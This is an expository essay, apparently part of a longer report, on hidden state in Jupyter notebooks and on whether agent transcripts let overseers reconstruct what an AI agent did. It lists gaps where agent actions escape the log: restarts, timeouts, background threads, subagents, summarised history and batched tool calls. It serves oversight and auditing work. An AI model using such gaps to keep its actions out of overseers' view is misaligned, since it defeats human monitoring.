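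The rule has such a large effect because one mismatch anywhere makes the whole notebook count as different. Suppose a notebook has ten outputs, and each has a 10% chance of some trivial change, such as a new warning. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten match is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. So about 65% of such notebooks would count as different, even if no important result had changed.

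Counters make this worse, since a single gap shifts every label after it. This may partly explain why half of the mismatched notebooks in the 2019 experiment had different results in more than 53% of their cells.

Looking only at finished notebooks also has a drawback, because they are not a random sample. A short notebook has fewer places to fail and fewer outputs that could differ. In the 2021 follow-up, notebooks with nine cells or fewer were about twice as likely as the average notebook to match their original results, and those with 37 or more were far less likely. If more long notebooks finished, the share of finished long notebooks with different results could easily be higher.

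### Scoring how similar two outputs are

A rule that allows only "same" or "different" cannot distinguish a changed font from a changed conclusion. In *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, Hossain, Koop and colleagues (2025) propose giving each output a similarity score from 0 to 1 instead. For two tables, the score is the share of entries that match in the rows and columns they have in common. For two images, it reflects how similar they are in structure, brightness and contrast. Decimal numbers score 1 if they differ by less than a billionth. The method also treats any two dates, file paths or memory addresses as matching.

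Hossain and colleagues tried the method on 15 notebooks that they had collected in 2018 and re-run in 2023. They chose notebooks with changed outputs and no errors, so the results can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are. Among 50 changed outputs that were neither printed text nor images, 19 scored above zero, including 14 tables but none of the 12 changed numbers.

Scores for tables are easy to interpret because they count the entries that agree, but scores for text are less reliable. One notebook counted the days until Christmas, and its printed message changed from "118 days" to "-1793 days", which is absurd but still scored 0.977. The text measure first averages three fractions: the share of the old text's characters that match the new text, the share of the new text's characters that match the old text, and a third fraction that falls if the matching characters are out of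 order. The original sentence has 47 characters, the new one has 49, and 45 match in order, so the fractions are 45/47, 45/49 and 1, which average about 0.96. A bonus for having the same opening letters raises the score further. The score is high because the number, the only part of the sentence that matters, makes up only a few of the characters.

Hossain and colleagues call this result satisfactory, since the two sentences are very similar, but for someone checking whether a result still holds, it is a false match. A plot in another of their notebooks scored only 0.666, although it showed the same curves after the re-run, in new colours, at a new size and without grid lines. Any cut-off that accepted the plot would also accept the message about Christmas.

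The method also averages the scores of all the outputs in a notebook. If 99 outputs match perfectly and the hundredth, which states the conclusion, scores zero, the notebook still gets 0.99. The separate scores are more useful than the average because a reviewer can use them to find the outputs that didn't match.

### Old code on other machines

Many of the notebooks in these collections are coursework, so they are not a sample of careful professional analysis. In 2019, a search for words such as "homework" and "assignment" picked out 22% of the unique notebooks on GitHub. The team's later reading of a random sample suggests that this crude test missed many. Of the 69 notebooks in the sample, 31 came from courses and only ten were related to academic work such as papers and theses. Students have little reason to keep an exercise working after they hand it in. But people probably take more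 care over notebooks they publish than over those they never share, so private notebooks could be worse.

Much of the code was also old by the time anyone re-ran it. In the 2019 collection, 36% of the Python notebooks used Python 2.7, which lost official support in 2020. The containers with many packages had recent versions that the original authors could not have used. Some biomedical repositories updated in 2023 still relied on unsupported versions of Python. A notebook could have been output consistent when its author saved it and still fail years later because a function in a package had been renamed or a file on a website had moved. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a newer approach that automatically rebuilds a suitable environment for each repository before running its notebooks.

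The large totals also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Repositories with ten or more notebooks held 61% of the notebooks in the 2019 collection and 76% of those in the 2023 biomedical one. Notebooks in the same repository often share packages and data, so one missing file can make dozens of them fail.

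## How much of the failure comes from hidden state

The overall re-run rates reflect both hidden state and other causes of failure, such as missing packages, lost data files and random numbers. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by looking for traces of unusual execution in saved notebooks, by searching for a cell order that reproduces the original outputs, and by fixing the other problems first. Their results are consistent with hidden state being anything from a minor cause to a major one, because most failed re-runs stop for some other reason before they could reveal it.

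### Traces in the execution counters

In their 2021 follow-up, Pimentel and colleagues examined the counters of 802,474 notebooks that had a single clear execution order. In 36.45% of them, at least one cell had run out of order. Gaps in the counters, which the team calls skips, appeared in 76.88% of the notebooks, and the average gap represented about 13 missing runs.

Some of these gaps come before the first cell. If a user runs a 14-cell notebook from top to bottom and then runs it all again without restarting the kernel, the cells end up numbered 15 to 28. Leaving out such cases, 66.15% of the notebooks had a gap somewhere after the first cell. A complete second run is less suspicious than a gap in the middle, but it isn't entirely safe, because it starts with every variable the first run left behind. If the user deleted a function's code between the two runs, the function would still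 be in memory during the second.

Popular notebooks were tidier. Only 22.37% had out-of-order cells and 57.54% had a gap.

A gap shows only that a run is missing, and the missing run may have changed nothing that matters. Koop's *Notebook Archaeology* examined what people typically run, using session histories that users had uploaded to GitHub. IPython, the software behind Jupyter's Python kernel, saves these histories on the user's computer, not in the notebook. Of the 447,244 executions in one part of the analysis, about 23% immediately repeated the same or nearly the same code, as people do when they fix a typo and try again. Each repeat leaves a gap, but if the first attempt failed before it changed anything, it left no hidden state.

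The counts also miss real cases, because editing a cell without rerunning it leaves no gap. They don't cover notebooks with no clear execution order either, some of which mix outputs from separate sessions. So 76.88% is the share of notebooks susceptible to one kind of problem, and the share with hidden state could be higher or lower.

### Sixty-nine notebooks read by hand

Pimentel and colleagues also read a random sample of 69 notebooks and found some edits that don't show up in the counters. In six notebooks (8.70%), someone had noticeably edited a cell after running it. Typically, the cell's output could not have come from its current code.

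These six are the most direct evidence of a mismatch in any of the large notebook studies, because no package or data file could make the visible code give the saved output. The sample is small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate in the whole collection runs from about 4% to 18%. A reader would also notice an edit only if the old output looked wrong for the new code. If someone changed a filter from 50 to 60 and didn't rerun the cell, the mismatch would probably go unnoticed.

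Out-of-order execution was more common in the sample. The team found it in 28 notebooks, where users had gone back to update a plot, reload data or change an algorithm. In 19 of these, a cell used a variable or function that, according to the execution counters, was defined only in a later run.

One of the sampled notebooks has a cell near the top, numbered 12, that defines tables called `cancellations`, `operations` and `airports`. A cell much further down, numbered 10, uses them, so the tables must already have existed at step 10. The user may have run the top cell earlier and rerun it at step 12, which overwrote its old number. Or the user may have created the tables in a different cell and later deleted it. The counters would be the same either way, but in the second case a fresh run might use different tables from the ones behind the saved output.

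Koop's results suggest that reruns explain most of this disorder. Koop counted how many of about 1.5 million cells used a name before the cell that defines it. There were 39,386 when the cells were ordered by their counters, but only 2,196 when they were read from top to bottom. So most people put definitions above the code that needs them, and the counters look disorderly largely because people later rerun those definitions. However, the test checks whether a name exists, not whether it has the right value, and it ignores names that no remaining cell defines, so a notebook that depends on a deleted function would pass.

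### Do notebooks with these traces fail more often?

Pimentel and colleagues compared notebooks that had a given feature with the collection as a whole. They used association rules, which measure how much more often an outcome $Y$ occurs when a feature $X$ is present:

$$\text{lift}(X \to Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

A lift of 1 means the feature makes no difference. One outcome was NameError, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. Another was whether the notebook gave the same results, ignoring changes in the counters. The table shows rates for the containers with standard Anaconda packages, with the lift in brackets.

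| Feature | Outcome | Rate in counter order | Rate from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap | NameError | 18.50% (1.27) | 4.63% (1.19) |
| Gap after the first cell | NameError | 20.32% (1.39) | 4.62% (1.18) |
| Gap after the first cell | Same results | 4.19% (0.64) | 5.28% (0.73) |
| Out-of-order cells | Same results | 2.23% (0.34) | 4.31% (0.59) |
| Imports a package | Same results | 4.11% (0.63) | 4.81% (0.66) |
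| 37 or more cells | Same results | 1.98% (0.30) | 2.62% (0.36) |

Notebooks with gaps hit more NameErrors, but the order of the re-run matters much more. Dividing each rate by its lift gives the rate for all notebooks, about 14.6% in counter order and 3.9% from top to bottom. The two re-runs cover almost exactly the same notebooks, so nearly three-quarters of the NameErrors in counter order came from the way the team replayed the notebooks. The match rate for notebooks with out-of-order cells also nearly doubles when the cells run from top to bottom, although it stays well below average.

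These are correlations, and each rule uses only one feature. Long notebooks probably have more gaps, but they also have more places to fail for any reason. Notebooks with 37 or more cells have an even lower match rate than notebooks with cells out of order. Importing a package doesn't create hidden state, yet it is associated with about as large a drop in the match rate as a gap is, presumably because packages go missing or change. A drop of that size is therefore weak evidence that hidden state caused the failures.

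### Searching for an order that works

If a notebook fails because its author ran the cells out of order, rerunning them in the author's order should reproduce the saved outputs. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2020), in *Restoring Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, built a tool called Osiris to search for such an order.

Osiris first discards text cells and cells that have no counter. The tool's documentation, *Osiris* (2020), lists three ways to run the rest: from top to bottom, in counter order, or in an order based on dependencies. For the third, Osiris works out which cells depend on which others and can then try every order those dependencies allow. Finally, it compares the new outputs with the saved ones, using a strict, weak or "best effort" match.

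In the earlier notebook, for example, the top cell set `rate` to 0.2, the bottom cell set it to 0.1, and the middle cell printed 100.0. The middle cell prints 200.0 if it runs right after the top cell and 100.0 if it runs right after the bottom one. Only the second order matches the saved output, so Osiris would keep that one.

Wang and colleagues report that 73% of 936 notebooks "executable in principle" were not reproducible by straightforward methods. Osiris reproduced 82.23% of executable notebooks, but out of a larger total (1,180 of 1,435). *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) lists the original Osiris sample as 5,393 notebooks, 82.6% of them non-executable, which leaves about 938. The 936 are therefore probably the notebooks that ran without help, and the 1,435 may be those that ran once Osiris could try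 running cells in other orders.

Freund and colleagues cite the 73% as the share of published notebooks that fail to reproduce, but its base excludes notebooks that couldn't run at all. Those are mostly the ones with missing packages and files, so the 73% comes closer to measuring changed outputs than the overall re-run rates do.

The rise from 27% to 82% can't all be due to cell order, though. Wang and colleagues examined nearly 1,000 notebooks by hand and listed eight causes of failure, only one of which is an inappropriate order of cells. The others are:

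- random numbers
- times and dates
- plots
- outside data, such as web pages
- decimal numbers that print differently on different machines
- collections that Python doesn't keep in a fixed order
- details of the computer and its software

Osiris also adds code to reduce the effect of random functions, and the 82.23% reflects all its methods together. Randomness could account for a large part of the gain. *MLDev* (2021), a paper on software for automating data-science experiments, cites research by Wang and colleagues as showing that nearly 40% of notebooks use functions that draw random numbers. Setting a seed afterwards can't recover a number that the notebook's author drew without one, so any match on such an output must come from a more lenient comparison or from luck.

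The more orders a tool tries, the more likely it is that one of them will reproduce the saved outputs, whether or not the author ran the cells that way. A matching order is therefore a hypothesis about what happened in the session, but it is stronger evidence about the notebook itself. If the code involves no randomness, and top-to-bottom order fails to reproduce the saved outputs while another order succeeds with the same packages and data, the notebook is not output consistent.

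Osiris can only rearrange the code that remains, so it can't restore a deleted cell or the earlier text of an edited one. The 255 executable notebooks it failed to reproduce may include some of the worst cases of hidden state, as well as notebooks that failed only because a web page had changed.

### Repairing the missing packages and files

Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out how many notebooks fail only because they lack something that was on the author's computer. They collected 42,546 Python notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars. When they installed the packages each repository listed and ran the cells from top to bottom, only 7,887 notebooks finished.

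They divided the 34,659 failed notebooks into two groups. The 27,272 "restorable" notebooks (78.7%) lacked a package, a file or the definition of a name. The 7,387 "pathologically non-executable" ones (21.3%) had errors, such as broken syntax, that nobody could fix without knowing what the author meant the code to do. The paper sometimes describes this second group as 21.3% of all notebooks, but by its own counts the group is 17.4% of the whole collection.

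"Restorable" describes the type of error, whether or not a repair succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to suggest package names, invent data files and write missing definitions. By their count, these fixes got 5.4% of the failed notebooks to run to the end and another 12.8% to run further than before. Even a complete repair can't test for hidden state if the data are invented, because the outputs will differ from the saved ones with or without hidden state.

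The undefined names are more informative. Only 404 notebooks had a NameError, and the missing definition appeared further down in just five of them. In the other 399, Nguyen and colleagues found no definition anywhere in the notebook. A deleted cell would produce this result, but so would an unfinished exercise.

Those 404 notebooks are 0.9% of the collection, whereas Pimentel and colleagues' 2019 experiment found NameErrors in 14.53% of notebooks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to popular notebooks being better maintained. Popularity does seem to help, since the rate was 0.65% in repositories with at least 1,000 stars and 2.09% in those with four to nine. But the 2019 experiment ran cells in counter order. When the 2021 follow-up ran them from top to bottom, the rate fell to about 3.9%, though the notebooks were no more popular.

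Earlier errors also hide later ones. A run that fails on an import in the first cell never reaches a call to a deleted function in the sixth. Nguyen and colleagues found missing-package errors in 23,476 notebooks, more than half the collection, and could install the right package for only 3,760 of them. So the true number of notebooks with undefined names is probably well above 404.

One of Nguyen and colleagues' case studies shows this masking. The notebook, a tutorial on a language model that writes text one character at a time, first stopped in cell 1 because the `utils` module was missing. After they installed it, the notebook stopped in cell 6 at a call to `softmax()`, which was not defined. The tutorial's text said the function was provided, and the saved notebook contained valid output, so the notebook's author must have had a working version.

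Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the notebook's author had moved or deleted the definition while the function was still in the kernel. Rerunning the whole notebook before publishing would not have revealed the problem, because the old function would have stayed in the kernel until it was restarted.

However, the missing module suggests that the failure may have come from a missing file rather than hidden state. Programmers often use `utils` as the name for a project's own file of helper functions. If the author's file contained `softmax()`, installing a public package called `utils` would have resolved the first error but left the function undefined. We can't tell from the saved notebook alone which explanation is correct.

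Missing data and package problems also obstruct people who repair notebooks by hand. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to run 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, spending up to an hour on problems other than software setup. Two notebooks reproduced fully and two remained undecided. They attributed 11 of the 15 failures to missing data, four to packages and none to cell order, but a notebook without its data seldom runs far enough for cell order to matter.

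### What containers left unexplained

The container system in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* rebuilds more of each notebook's environment by installing the packages that a repository declares and any others that its notebooks import. Its developers tested it on 443 notebooks from 116 repositories linked to biomedical papers. It fixed installation errors in 64 of 96 repositories, which the paper reports as resolving 66.7% of dependency failures.

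The developers then scored each notebook by the share of its code cells that gave identical output. Even in the containers, 238 notebooks (53.7%) scored 0.2 or less, and only 15 matched completely. In the paper's account of this gap, "while the code executes, the specific results often diverge". If that were right, 53.7% might be a fair estimate of the combined effect of randomness and hidden state.

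Only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without an error, so at least 179 of the 238 low-scoring notebooks must have hit one. Missing modules, missing files and other import problems made up 307 of the 384 recorded failures, or 80%. A list of packages can install successfully and still be incomplete or specify the wrong versions.

The scoring magnifies these failures. The system keeps running cells after an error, so if the second cell can't load a data file, every later cell that needs the data will fail too. A single missing file can bring a notebook's score close to zero, even if its author ran every cell once and in order. A variable may also be undefined in such a run only because the cell meant to create it failed.

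Some of the clean runs will have given different results only because the code makes calls whose results can vary between runs, such as generating a random number or reading the current time. An automatic search found such calls in 114 notebooks (25.7%). Finding a call doesn't show that it changed an output, and a fixed seed can make it harmless.

### The range that the evidence supports

The best evidence for a lower limit is that six of 69 notebooks read by hand had visibly edited cells. By that count, about 9% of public notebooks have saved outputs that don't match their code, excluding edits a reader couldn't see and mismatches from reruns and deletions.

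The 2021 follow-up gives an upper limit on hidden-state mismatches among notebooks that ran to the end. A notebook is output consistent if a top-to-bottom run reproduces its saved outputs, so any mismatches must be among the notebooks whose outputs differed. In the containers with many packages, 52% of the notebooks that finished still differed after the team normalised everything except images. The figure would be 41% if all the changed images were harmless. Random numbers, new package versions and changed data explain an unknown part of either figure.

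So the evidence is compatible with a share from about one notebook in ten to about one in two. The two limits describe different groups, because one comes from a hand-read sample of the whole collection and the other from only the notebooks that finished, about a quarter of the total. Neither limit includes leftover variables that don't affect any saved output.

No study narrows this range to a single rate, mainly because a saved notebook doesn't contain its history. Koop found thousands of session histories on GitHub but had no effective way to link them to the notebooks they came from. Researchers also lack a standard metric for whether two outputs are the same, as Hossain and colleagues noted in 2025. To measure the rate directly, researchers would need the full history of each session and several fresh runs on the same computer right after the author saves the notebook. The packages and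 data would then match the original session, and repeating the fresh run would show which outputs vary by chance.

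## Whether an append-only transcript protects agents from the notebook problem

Notebooks mislead readers mainly because the file does not keep a full history of what was run. An agent's transcript normally does, which is the best reason to doubt that the notebook figures apply to agents. Mao and colleagues make this argument in their paper on I-PTC, the system that keeps one namespace for a whole task. They accept that hidden state causes trouble for notebook users, but think it matters less for agents "because the interaction history is linear". The harness appends all code, outputs and errors to the record as they occur, so the agent can consult the whole record before acting again.

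The argument is correct under certain conditions. The official documentation of current agents and interpreters describes many situations in which those conditions fail.

### Why the argument works

In the earlier calibration example, a user multiplied a reading of 12 by 1.8, changed the factor to 1.85 and ran the cell again. The notebook showed only the second factor. If an agent had done the same work, the transcript would contain all three steps:

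```python
signal = np.array([12.0])    # action 1
signal *= 1.8                # action 2
signal *= 1.85               # action 3
```

A reader can multiply the numbers and get 39.96, the value the interpreter holds. Edited and deleted cells also stop being a problem, because the transcript still contains the code that ran.

For this to work in general, five things have to be true:

- The reader knows the starting state.
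- Only the agent's own code changes the state.
- The transcript contains every block of code, word for word and in the order it ran.
- The transcript contains each block's complete output.
- Nothing from outside affects the code unless the transcript contains it.

The reader can then calculate each state from the one before and check the calculation against the outputs. The outputs also matter because they are usually the transcript's only record of outside inputs, such as a reply from a website.

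If all five premises hold, the transcript records every change of state, though readers may fail to trace some of them. The estimates for public notebooks concern files that may no longer contain the explanation for their outputs, so they don't measure how often an agent's transcript misleads its readers.

Even with an append-only transcript, someone who starts reading in the middle will usually need earlier blocks to understand the current one. Mao and colleagues took the code blocks that GPT-5.4 wrote in their tests and reran each one in an empty namespace. Of these blocks, 61% failed because a variable, import or function was missing. The share that depends on earlier state may be higher, because some blocks could run in an empty namespace but give a different result.

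Having all the code in the order it ran may not be enough either. In *CRANE-LLM*, Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the cells of a notebook in the order they had run, and asked whether the next cell would crash. They tested 111 notebooks that crashed and a repaired version of each. Adding facts from the live kernel, such as the dimensions of a table, raised the models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In one notebook, the code built a network that sorted images into five categories, but the data had only two, and no line of code gave the number of categories in the data.

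The models in this comparison otherwise had only the source code. A transcript also contains outputs, so the gap is probably smaller for its reader. Newer models may also be better at tracing code, but no model can work out the contents of a file it hasn't seen by tracing code.

Mao and colleagues' tests nearly satisfied all five premises. The agents worked with simulated services that always gave the same results for the same starting state and sequence of calls. The median block of code finished in under a hundredth of a second, and no task had more than two requests from the user. The researchers graded the final answers and the final state of the simulated services, so they didn't measure how often a reader of the transcript would be wrong about a variable. They list stale variables and unintended side effects among the risks of their system, and say longer sessions may make such errors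 worse.

The premises are less likely to hold throughout a longer run because they have to hold at every step. If each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an unlogged change, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of including at least one such change.

### Restarts and expired sessions

The interpreter can be replaced partway through a transcript. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a hosted service in which a container expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards the container's data, including any Python objects in memory. In the service's automatic mode, a new request reuses an earlier container if it is still active and otherwise creates a new one. The agent's code can look the same either way, but the response includes the container's identifier, so a reader can spot the switch if the log keeps the identifier. Retrieving a container's details also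 counts as use and restarts the 20 minutes, so checking on a container can keep it from expiring.

The container can change even within a single turn. Anthropic's hosted service sometimes pauses a long turn and waits for the customer's application to send a request to continue. If that request leaves out the container's identifier, the rest of the turn runs in a new container without the files from the first part.

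Jupyter provides a similar marker for restarts. Under its messaging specification, a kernel labels its messages with a session identifier, which should change when the kernel restarts. A restart clears the variables but often leaves files and other processes alone. Some harnesses restart the kernel themselves. PantheonOS's *IntegratedNotebookToolSet*, for example, gives agents notebook tools with automatic recovery after a crash. If a harness restarts the kernel without adding a message to the transcript, the reader has no direct sign that the variables are gone.

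Often the next block of code will fail with a NameError, which makes the restart obvious. But agents can write code that copes with missing variables:

```python
if "emailed" not in globals():
    emailed = set()
```

Suppose an agent starts each batch of emails with these lines, reads the customer list from a file, and skips anyone already in `emailed`. The first batch needs the lines in order to work. But after an unnoticed restart, `emailed` is empty again, so the agent emails the same customers a second time without any error.

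The reader also needs to know which rules the interpreter follows. Here an agent runs two shell commands in separate actions:

```bash
export STAGE=test        # action 1
./deploy.sh "$STAGE"     # action 2
```

Anthropic has two command-line tools named Bash, and they can pass different values to the script. With the one it offers to developers, the application keeps one shell process alive, so the script receives the word "test". Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs each command in a separate process, and by default a variable set in one command isn't available in the next. There, the script would receive an empty value, or whatever `STAGE` was before the session began.

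OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had both kinds of interpreter. Daniel Vaughan's *The Codex CLI JavaScript REPL* (2026) describes a JavaScript interpreter that keeps variables between calls. The experimental Codex mode that Mao and colleagues tested in July 2026 ran every call in a fresh sandbox.

### Code that stops partway

When code fails with an ordinary error, a reader can usually work out which statements ran before the error. When a time limit stops the code, the stopping point depends on the speed of the machine and the network, which the transcript doesn't record.

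Anthropic's hosted service limits each block of Python to 90 seconds when Claude's code can call other tools. Suppose a block corrects 50,000 records in place, one at a time. If it times out without printing its progress, the transcript contains the full loop and a timeout message, but readers can't tell whether the block corrected 500 records or 49,000.

Tool calls have their own time limit. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes, Claude's code pauses while the customer's application carries out a call. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the code gets a timeout error, and Claude typically tries again. In the documentation's example, the result has a return code of 0, which normally means success, so a program that searches transcripts for non-zero codes would miss the timeout.

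The call that timed out may still have worked. If the application made a payment but responded too late, a retry would make a second payment, but the transcript would show one failed call and one successful one.

By default, if a command hasn't finished after two minutes, Claude Code usually moves it to the background and lets it continue instead of stopping it. Claude receives a clear message about this, with the path of the file that collects the output. But a reader who is used to other tools could easily assume that the command had stopped, when it might still be changing files during the next ten actions.

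On Linux, users can also cap the memory commands can use. If commands can't stay under the cap, the operating system kills one, and Anthropic warns that the command's result won't show that the cap was the cause.

The agent system OpenClaw has a sensible rule for some of these cases. Its code interpreter starts fresh each time, so no variables carry over, but a block that fails may already have used tools that changed something elsewhere. The documentation advises inspecting those effects instead of running the block again, which avoids doing the work twice and adds some of the missing information to the transcript.

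### Shortened output

Missing output is often harmless. If an agent sorts a table whose contents the reader knows, the reader can recover the result by sorting it too. The loss is permanent when the output was the only record of data from outside the environment, such as a list of prices from a website.

Claude Code writes a command's output to a file as the command runs. By default it reads back at most 30,000 characters, and if a successful result is too long, Claude gets a preview and the file's path. An overseer with access to that file could see more than Claude did, but if the harness saves only the conversation, the overseer sees no more than the preview.

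### Background threads and processes

Code can go on changing the state after its action has ended. In this example, the price of a bolt starts at 0.10, and the agent starts a thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest:

```python
def refresh():                             # action 1
    time.sleep(5)
    prices["bolt"] = 0.12
    print("prices updated")
threading.Thread(target=refresh).start()

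order = 500 * prices["bolt"]               # action 2
```

The first action finishes almost at once, but the price changes five seconds later. If the second action runs before the change, `order` is 50, and if it runs afterwards, `order` is 60. The transcript contains every line of code in the right order, but that isn't enough to determine the value of `order`.

The message "prices updated" might help, but it can appear in the wrong place or not at all. A kernel signals when it has finished a request, and Jupyter's specification doesn't define how programs should handle output that arrives after that. A harness that stopped collecting output at the signal would lose the message.

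The developers of IPython's kernel have also changed their minds about where such output belongs. Version 6.29 attached a thread's output to the cell that started the thread, but version 7.1 went back to the older default of attaching it to the most recent cell. In 7.1, "prices updated" could appear under an action that has nothing to do with prices.

Separate processes cause the same problem over longer periods, because they can keep changing the environment after the transcript ends. In Claude Code, for example, a background command started in the main conversation keeps running after Claude's final response, and in a local interactive session it has no time limit.

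### Other people and agents

A human colleague can work in the same kernel as an agent. In Jupyter, a harness can record the colleague's code fairly easily, because the kernel broadcasts the code of ordinary requests to every connected program and labels each message so that programs can tell whose request it belongs to. But if the harness saves only its own requests, it will miss the colleague's code. If the colleague reloads a table, for example, the agent's later results will seem to come from the old data.

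Like silent requests, some other changes bypass the rebroadcast. A request can include extra expressions for the kernel to evaluate after the main code, but the rebroadcast contains only the main code. These expressions are meant for looking up values, but one such as `readings.pop()` would remove a number from the list. Kernels can also let someone using a debugger copy a variable into the main namespace, under a name of their choice, without running a cell.

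Newer kernels can run several requests at once. Jupyter's *Kernel subshells* describes separate threads within one process that share its variables. IPython's kernel added this as an experimental feature in version 7.0. Suppose two threads run `stock = stock - 30` at the same time, when `stock` is 100. The result is normally 40, but it is 70 if both threads read the old value before either writes a new one. An overseer can't distinguish these cases even with a complete log of both requests, because the kernel no longer runs requests in a single order.

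Agents also share environments with each other. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The main agent receives only the subagent's final result, not its tool calls, so an overseer who reads only the main conversation won't see which files the subagent changed or how.

In Claude Code, if someone or something else has changed a file since Claude last read it, Claude can still replace a passage that matches the current text exactly and in only one place. The result includes a note that the file contains other changes, but the note doesn't identify them.

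### Summaries of earlier work

Mao and colleagues' argument also depends on the agent having its full history. Their agents did, because I-PTC runs averaged only about 7,000 to 13,000 tokens of distinct text. Much longer runs may not fit in a model's context, the text it can take in at once. Harnesses then often replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. Claude Code calls this compaction, and Anthropic's *Claude Code docs map* lists a guide to what survives it.

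A summary can leave out the detail that matters. In the earlier example, the line `clean = raw` gave one list two names, so removing an entry from `clean` also removed it from `raw`. A reasonable summary might be "loaded the data into `raw` and made a cleaned version called `clean`". An agent that relied on this summary would treat `raw` as the original data, and might report results from it as if they came from the full set.

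If the harness saves the full conversation separately, the overseer can find the original line and may understand the state better than the agent does. The overseer has only the same summary as the agent if the harness saves just what the model last received.

### Which causes leave a trace

The table sorts the causes for an overseer who has the agent's code and the outputs that the agent received.

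| Cause | Kind of change | What would let a reader work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Change through a second name, or many actions earlier | Untraced | Closer reading |
| Shell variable that doesn't persist | Usually untraced | Knowing which tool ran the command |
| Restart or new container | Unrecorded | A container or kernel identifier beside each action |
| Timeout partway through a loop | Unrecorded | Progress messages, or an inspection afterwards |
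| Shortened output | Untraced if the reader can recompute it, otherwise unrecorded | The full output |
| Background thread | Unrecorded | The exact times of its changes and of the agent's actions |
| Person in the same kernel | Unrecorded | The kernel's broadcasts, unless the change bypassed them |
| Subagent working on the same files | Unrecorded | The subagent's own transcript |
| Summary of earlier work | Untraced if the full history exists, otherwise unrecorded | The full history |

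A harness could capture several of the unrecorded changes with a small addition to the log. For example, containers and kernels already have identifiers, so the harness only has to save them. The effects of threads are harder to record because they can depend on timing differences too small for most logs to show.

After an unrecorded change, later output can show the reader the current state again. If the agent prints the whole price list after the thread has finished, the reader knows the prices and can work out later values from them. The value of `order` remains unknown, because the agent computed it before the printout.

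### Agents that hand over a notebook

The transcript helps only if someone reads it. Many agents now work directly on notebooks, and the person who asked for the work may look only at the finished file. The agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code can plan a notebook, create its cells and run them to check the result. Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in Cortex Code Desktop* describes an agent that writes code, runs cells, reads the results and tries again. The notebook keeps only the last version of each cell, even if the transcript keeps every attempt, so it can have every kind of hidden state from the earlier examples.

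Claude Code has a partial safeguard. When its notebook tool replaces a code cell, it clears that cell's saved output and execution counter, so the old output can't remain under the new code, but it leaves outputs further down unchanged. If Claude used this tool to edit the loading cell in the earlier health policy example, the notebook would still show the outdated comparison of Texas and New York until someone reran that test. Anthropic's documentation advises rerunning any cells that use what the edited cell defines, but Claude or the user has to identify them.

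Some tools let an agent change the kernel without leaving a record in the notebook. Datalayer's *execute_code*, for example, runs code in a notebook's kernel but doesn't save it in the file. Its instructions forbid using it for imports or variable assignments that affect later cells, but recommend it for quick calculations and for commands such as `%pip install`, which installs a package. A notebook that depends on a package installed this way will run for the agent but fail on a colleague's computer if the package isn't installed there. An agent could also follow the letter of the rule and still change the data, because a line such as `readings.pop()` removes an item from `readings` without assigning a variable.

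Reviewers can also create hidden state. Snowflake shows "Keep" and "Undo" buttons beside each cell the agent has written. If the agent has already run the cell, removing its text doesn't reverse its effects on the variables unless the software also restores the kernel. A reviewer who rejects a faulty cleaning step could therefore remove it from the notebook while its changes remain in the table.

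Stale outputs can also mislead the agent. When Claude Code reads a notebook file, it gets all the cells with their saved outputs. tianpan.co's *Notebooks Are Hostile Territory for Coding Agents* argues that this affects agents more than people, because a person may remember when a plot was made, while the agent has only the file. The argument is plausible but isn't based on measurement. A notebook's problem can thus spread to a transcript, which would accurately record the stale output the agent read along with the wrong conclusion the agent drew from it.

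The large re-run studies can't show how often this happens with agents, because they mostly cover notebooks that people wrote before coding agents were common. The rate for agents could be lower, since an agent can restart the kernel and run every cell from the top before handing over the file, without getting bored. It could be higher if the agent tries dozens of versions in one kernel and skips that final re-run.

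## Actions and effects that never reach the log

A transcript usually has one entry for each block of code the agent ran, but a single block can carry out hundreds of actions. Some of those actions leave no trace in the output, and others happen in programs that the harness doesn't monitor. An append-only transcript can therefore omit most of what the agent did, even though nothing is ever deleted from it.

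### One entry for many actions

Suppose an agent runs this block against a company's live billing service:

```python
for customer in list_customers():
    if get_balance(customer) < 0:
        send_reminder(customer)
print("done")
```

If the company has 200 customers, the block looks up 200 balances and sends between zero and 200 emails. The transcript contains one action and the word "done". A reader can see which rule the agent applied, but not who received an email, because the code never printed the balances. The emails are unrecorded changes. If the agent had emailed everyone on a list it had already printed, a reader could work out the recipients, assuming every call succeeded.

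Developers often want this compression. When a model calls tools one at a time, the harness adds each call and its result to the conversation, and the accumulated raw results can make the model perform worse. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes the calls, and the results stay in the program's variables. *ProgAgent* (2026) presents having less tool output in the conversation as an advantage. *HyperTool* (2026) notes that when a block passes one tool's output straight to the next, the intermediate states don't appear in the main trace.

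The agent may have no use for those intermediate states, since it only needs to know that the job is finished, but an overseer investigating one customer's complaint needs to know whether that customer got an email.

### Action coverage and record fidelity

A log can also record an action in too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but omits the query's arguments and the data returned. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent looked up one address or copied every customer record.

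Nian and colleagues use two measures to separate missing actions from missing details. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for the actions it covers:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|S_{\text{cov}}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}, \qquad \text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s)|}$$

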